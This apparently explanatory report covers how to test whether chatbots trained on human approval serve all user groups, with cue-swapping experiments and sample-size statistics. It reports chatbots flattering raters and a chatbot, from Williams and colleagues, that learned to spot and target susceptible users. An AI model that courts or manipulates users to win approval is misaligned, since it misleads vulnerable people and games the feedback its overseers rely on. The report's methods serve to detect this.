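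### A mixture of chatbots for the worst-served language

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Arena votes to examine which chatbot, or mixture of chatbots, would serve all language groups reasonably well. It compares 23 chatbots using 37,109 votes on prompts in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. About 71% of the votes were on English prompts.

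Khalaf and colleagues start from a maximal lottery, which chooses a chatbot at random, with probabilities set so that no rival beats the lottery on average. Nash learning applies the same idea to a chatbot's answers. If one chatbot beats all the others in the pooled vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. They proposed a robust lottery, which instead maximizes its lowest win rate in any group against any rival.

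In an invented example, 70% of a larger language group prefers chatbot A to chatbot B, and 70% of a smaller group prefers B. The table shows each group's lowest win rate against A or B. This rate can't exceed 50%, because a chatbot might be compared with itself.

| What users get | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 30% |
| A or B, with equal chances | 40% | 40% |
| A for the larger group, B for the smaller | 50% | 50% |

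The robust lottery would choose the equal mixture, which helps the smaller group but hurts the larger one. The option in the last row helps the smaller group more, without hurting the larger one. A company can see which language a prompt is in, so it could send each prompt to the chatbot that speakers of that language prefer. A mixture makes more sense when the company can't tell which group a user belongs to.

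On the real votes, the maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided its choices among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues tested such mixtures on held-out votes. Giving more protection to the worst-served groups raised win rates for those groups and modestly lowered them for the best-served groups. They found the same trade-off between ethnic groups in HUMAINE's data.

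Robust lotteries also limit what a company can gain by entering many versions of a chatbot, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding copies no better than the original does not change the probabilities of other companies' chatbots.

The study's examples of groups with opposite preferences are less convincing. English voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Chinese, Polish and Russian voters preferred Gemini. But only 5 Chinese, 17 Polish and 10 Russian comparisons support that contrast. One changed vote could reverse a 3–2 result among the Chinese voters.

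The researchers also picked the pairs with the most disagreement out of 253. If every pair were evenly matched, all three smaller groups would disagree with the English voters on about one pair in eight by chance, or about 32 pairs. The improvement on unused votes is much better evidence that languages differ than these individual pairs are.

### Results for newer chatbots

The Arena votes date from April to July 2025, and later chatbots may divide people differently. In December 2025, Prolific's *Product Updates* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead on HUMAINE. Age was still the largest source of disagreement, but the top chatbots did similarly well across demographic groups. Some lower-ranked ones varied considerably.

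VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reports that the chatbot ranked first for trust, ethics and safety 69% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor. The headline could be misread to mean that 69% of people trusted it. When several chatbots are close together, a small improvement can greatly change how often one ranks first. In the original HUMAINE study, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie.

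In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared ten chatbots without using human approval. They simulated 48,540 conversations with varied users and had a language model check for behaviour that experts considered helpful or harmful. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, a majority agreed with the language model. The chatbots' ranking changed with the simulated user's age. A developer could combine this measure with ratings to find a chatbot that an age group likes but that treats that group badly, although simulated users may not behave like real ones.

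### Comparing approval before and after training

Groups of people can prefer different finished chatbots even if no chatbot learned to court them. The chatbots come from different companies, which trained them on different text, gave them different instructions and may have hired different raters. Young Americans may prefer Magistral even if Mistral never collected a rating from any of them. To test for courting, a developer has to compare versions of the same chatbot that differ only in their training on approval.

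The simplest test is to save the version from just before training on pooled approval and have new raters compare it with the version from just after. If training changed nothing that raters care about, each version should win half the time. Evaluators have to separate the results by group, because an overall win rate of 56% for the new version could come from 56% in every group, or from 65% in a group that makes up 70% of raters and 35% among the other 30%.

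The raters in this test should not have supplied training data, because the aim is to find out what the chatbot does for people like them. All groups should judge answers to the same prompts. If each group writes its own, as HUMAINE's participants did, a difference in win rates might reflect differences in what people asked. A second round with people's own prompts could show how much the difference in win rates matters in everyday use.

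To rule out flattery, someone also needs to check the answers' accuracy without knowing which version produced them. The developer should change nothing else at the same time, whereas OpenAI combined more than one change in its GPT-4o update.

### Changing the mix of raters

A before-and-after test can show that one group gained and another lost, but not that the first group gained because it had more influence. Training might have made the chatbot's answers shorter because the raters' instructions asked for short answers, and one group might happen to like them. To find out whether influence was the cause, the developer can train copies of the chatbot on different mixes of raters and have both groups compare each copy with the original.

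This table shows invented results that would point to different explanations. Each cell gives the new copy's win rate in group X, then in group Y.

| Share of training ratings from X and Y | Training courts the larger group | Training improves answers for both | Training favours X for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 65%, 35% | 56%, 56% | 65%, 35% |
| 50% and 50% | 51%, 51% | 56%, 56% | 65%, 35% |
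| 30% and 70% | 35%, 65% | 56%, 56% | 65%, 35% |

A developer with only the first row could not tell courting from the explanation in the last column. Ali and colleagues came close to this design, but their groups did not rate the finished models.

Changing the mix of raters also changes how much the chatbot can learn about each group. To separate this from a group's influence, the developer could keep every comparison and change only how much it counts in training. If counting each of group Y's comparisons twice makes the chatbot better for Y and worse for X, the cause is Y's greater influence, because the comparisons have not changed.

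Two copies of a chatbot can also differ by chance, even if they learned from the same data. So the developer would need to train several copies on each mix and check whether copies trained on different mixes differ more than copies trained on the same mix. This would be expensive for a large chatbot. A cheaper first step is to train only the reward models, use each one to choose among answers the original chatbot has already written, and have both groups rate the chosen answers. That would show which answers each mix rewards, though full training might change the chatbot further.

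### Swapping cues to detect targeting

Testing a system by changing the mix of raters can fail to detect targeting. Williams and colleagues' chatbot targeted susceptible users whether they were common or rare, so a developer who varied their share might have seen little change and concluded that the chatbot wasn't courting any group.

To detect targeting, a tester can send two prompts that are identical except for a cue about the user. One might read, "I usually drive into town. Would closing our high street to cars hurt the shops?" The other would begin "I usually take the bus into town" instead. Because chatbots vary their answers, the tester needs many answers to each version. Judges who can't see the cue could then record whether each answer mentions parking and whether it mentions customers who arrive on foot.

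The tester should do this before and after training on approval. Suppose that before training, 54% of answers to drivers and 50% of answers to bus passengers stress parking, and that afterwards the figures are 75% and 40%. The gap between the groups has grown from 4 points to 35, so training has added 31. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT and the identity tests by Fu and colleagues had no figures from before training.

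The tester also needs a cue that should make no difference, such as a favourite colour, to measure how much any extra detail changes the answers. Even a favourite colour may not be neutral, because Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to use it to recognize susceptible users.

Some differences in answers are helpful, so the clearest test cases are questions whose correct answer does not depend on who is asking, such as how sales changed after a past closure. For advice, expert judges would have to decide whether the cue about the user's group justifies a different answer.

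To separate targeting from flattery, the tester can vary the user's identity and stated opinion independently and check whether drivers and passengers get different answers when neither has stated an opinion.

Cue swapping reveals only the effects of cues that someone thinks to test. A chatbot might respond to spelling, the time of day or a habit mentioned weeks earlier. To find candidates, the developer could check which details in the training conversations predict that a user will reward a particular kind of answer, then swap those details. With users' permission, the developer could also repeat the same question after different real conversation histories.

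### Small groups and chance findings

A random sample of 1,000 comparisons contains only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of raters. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons it is about 11 percentage points, so a group that likes both versions equally could easily produce a win rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the new version's true win rate in that group had fallen to 35%, a standard test would detect the fall only about a quarter of the time.

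The next table shows how many randomly sampled comparisons a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a shift away from 50%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Group's share of raters | Its comparisons in a sample of 1,000 | Standard error | Total needed to detect a 10-point shift | Total needed to detect a 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 2.9 points | 650 | 2,600 |
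| 10% | 100 | 5 points | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 2% | 20 | 11 points | 9,800 | 39,200 |

A developer who can identify the group in advance can recruit from it directly. About 200 comparisons from its members would then be enough to detect a 10-point shift, instead of 9,800 from everyone. HUMAINE recruited its groups this way, but some combinations of groups were still rare. It had only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, and 54 from Asian supporters.

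These calculations assume that comparisons are independent. If 20 comparisons come from two people who each made ten, they mostly show what those two people like. The effective number of comparisons is

n / [1 + (m − 1) × c]

where m is the number of comparisons per person and c is the correlation between one person's choices. With ten comparisons each and a correlation of 0.2, those 20 comparisons provide about as much information as seven from different people. Outside researchers can't make this correction for Arena's anonymous votes.

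When many groups are tested, some will appear to gain or lose by chance. With 22 independent groups and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 68%. Dividing the threshold by 22 brings that chance back below 5% but nearly doubles the number of comparisons each group needs. Another approach is to explore half the data, choose a few groups that seem to have become worse off, and test only those on the other half.

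Researchers can also reduce false findings by pulling each group's result toward the overall average, as HUMAINE's model does. A simple version is

adjusted rate = overall rate + k × (group's rate − overall rate), with k = v/(v + s²)

where s is the standard error and v measures how much the groups' true rates vary. Suppose the overall rate is 56%, the groups' true rates typically differ from it by about 5 points, and a 2% group has a measured rate of 35% from 20 comparisons. Then k is about 1/6, and the adjusted rate is 52.5%. This is a sensible estimate if the group resembles the others, but if its true rate really is 35%, the adjustment has hidden a serious loss. For groups that might come to serious harm, a developer may do better to collect more data than to rely on the adjustment.

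### Groups without labels

If demographics explain so little of how people judge, comparing demographic groups could miss a division between people who enjoy praise and people who dislike it.

One way to find such blocs is to group raters by their past choices, which requires several comparisons from each person. HUMAINE has too few for this, since its 119,890 judgements, five for each comparison, amount to about one comparison per participant. Community Notes has enough data because X records how each person has rated many notes.

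Grouping people by their votes and then using the same votes to measure disagreement between the groups would give a misleading result. Suppose everyone chooses between long and short answers by flipping a coin. Some people will choose long answers more often by chance, and if a researcher puts them in one group, that group will seem to prefer long answers. To avoid this, the researcher could form the groups using half of each person's votes and test for a difference in the other half. With random voters, the difference would disappear.

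Even a real bloc's preference can be hard to interpret. A bloc that prefers long answers might contain students who need more explanation, or people who judge quality by length without reading closely. The developer might want to serve the students but not reward length for its own sake. Follow-up questions or interviews could help tell the two groups apart.

### What privacy rules out

The characteristics that would be most useful in these tests are often ones people want to keep private, such as politics, ethnicity and mental health. European data protection law restricts how companies can use this information. A person who depends heavily on a chatbot may not realize it, or may not want to tell the company that runs it.

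Publishing detailed results can also identify people. If only 26 participants share an ethnicity and party, reporting their age and region as well could single someone out. Merging small groups or leaving them out protects their members but hides how well the chatbot serves them.

One way to protect raters' privacy is to have some of them report the wrong group at random, so that no individual's answer is certain. If two groups are equally large and a quarter of people report the wrong one, the measured difference between the groups will be half the true difference, and the developer will need about four times as many comparisons to detect it. For a group that makes up 2% of raters, the method fails almost completely, because only about 6% of the people who report belonging to it really do.

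A developer could instead ask an independent organization to recruit volunteers, keep their personal details and report only totals for each group. This would also keep the details away from the people training the chatbot, who could otherwise use them to predict what each user will reward, which is the information a system needs to target users. But volunteers who agree to share sensitive details may differ from other users, and the people most easily harmed may be the least likely to take part.
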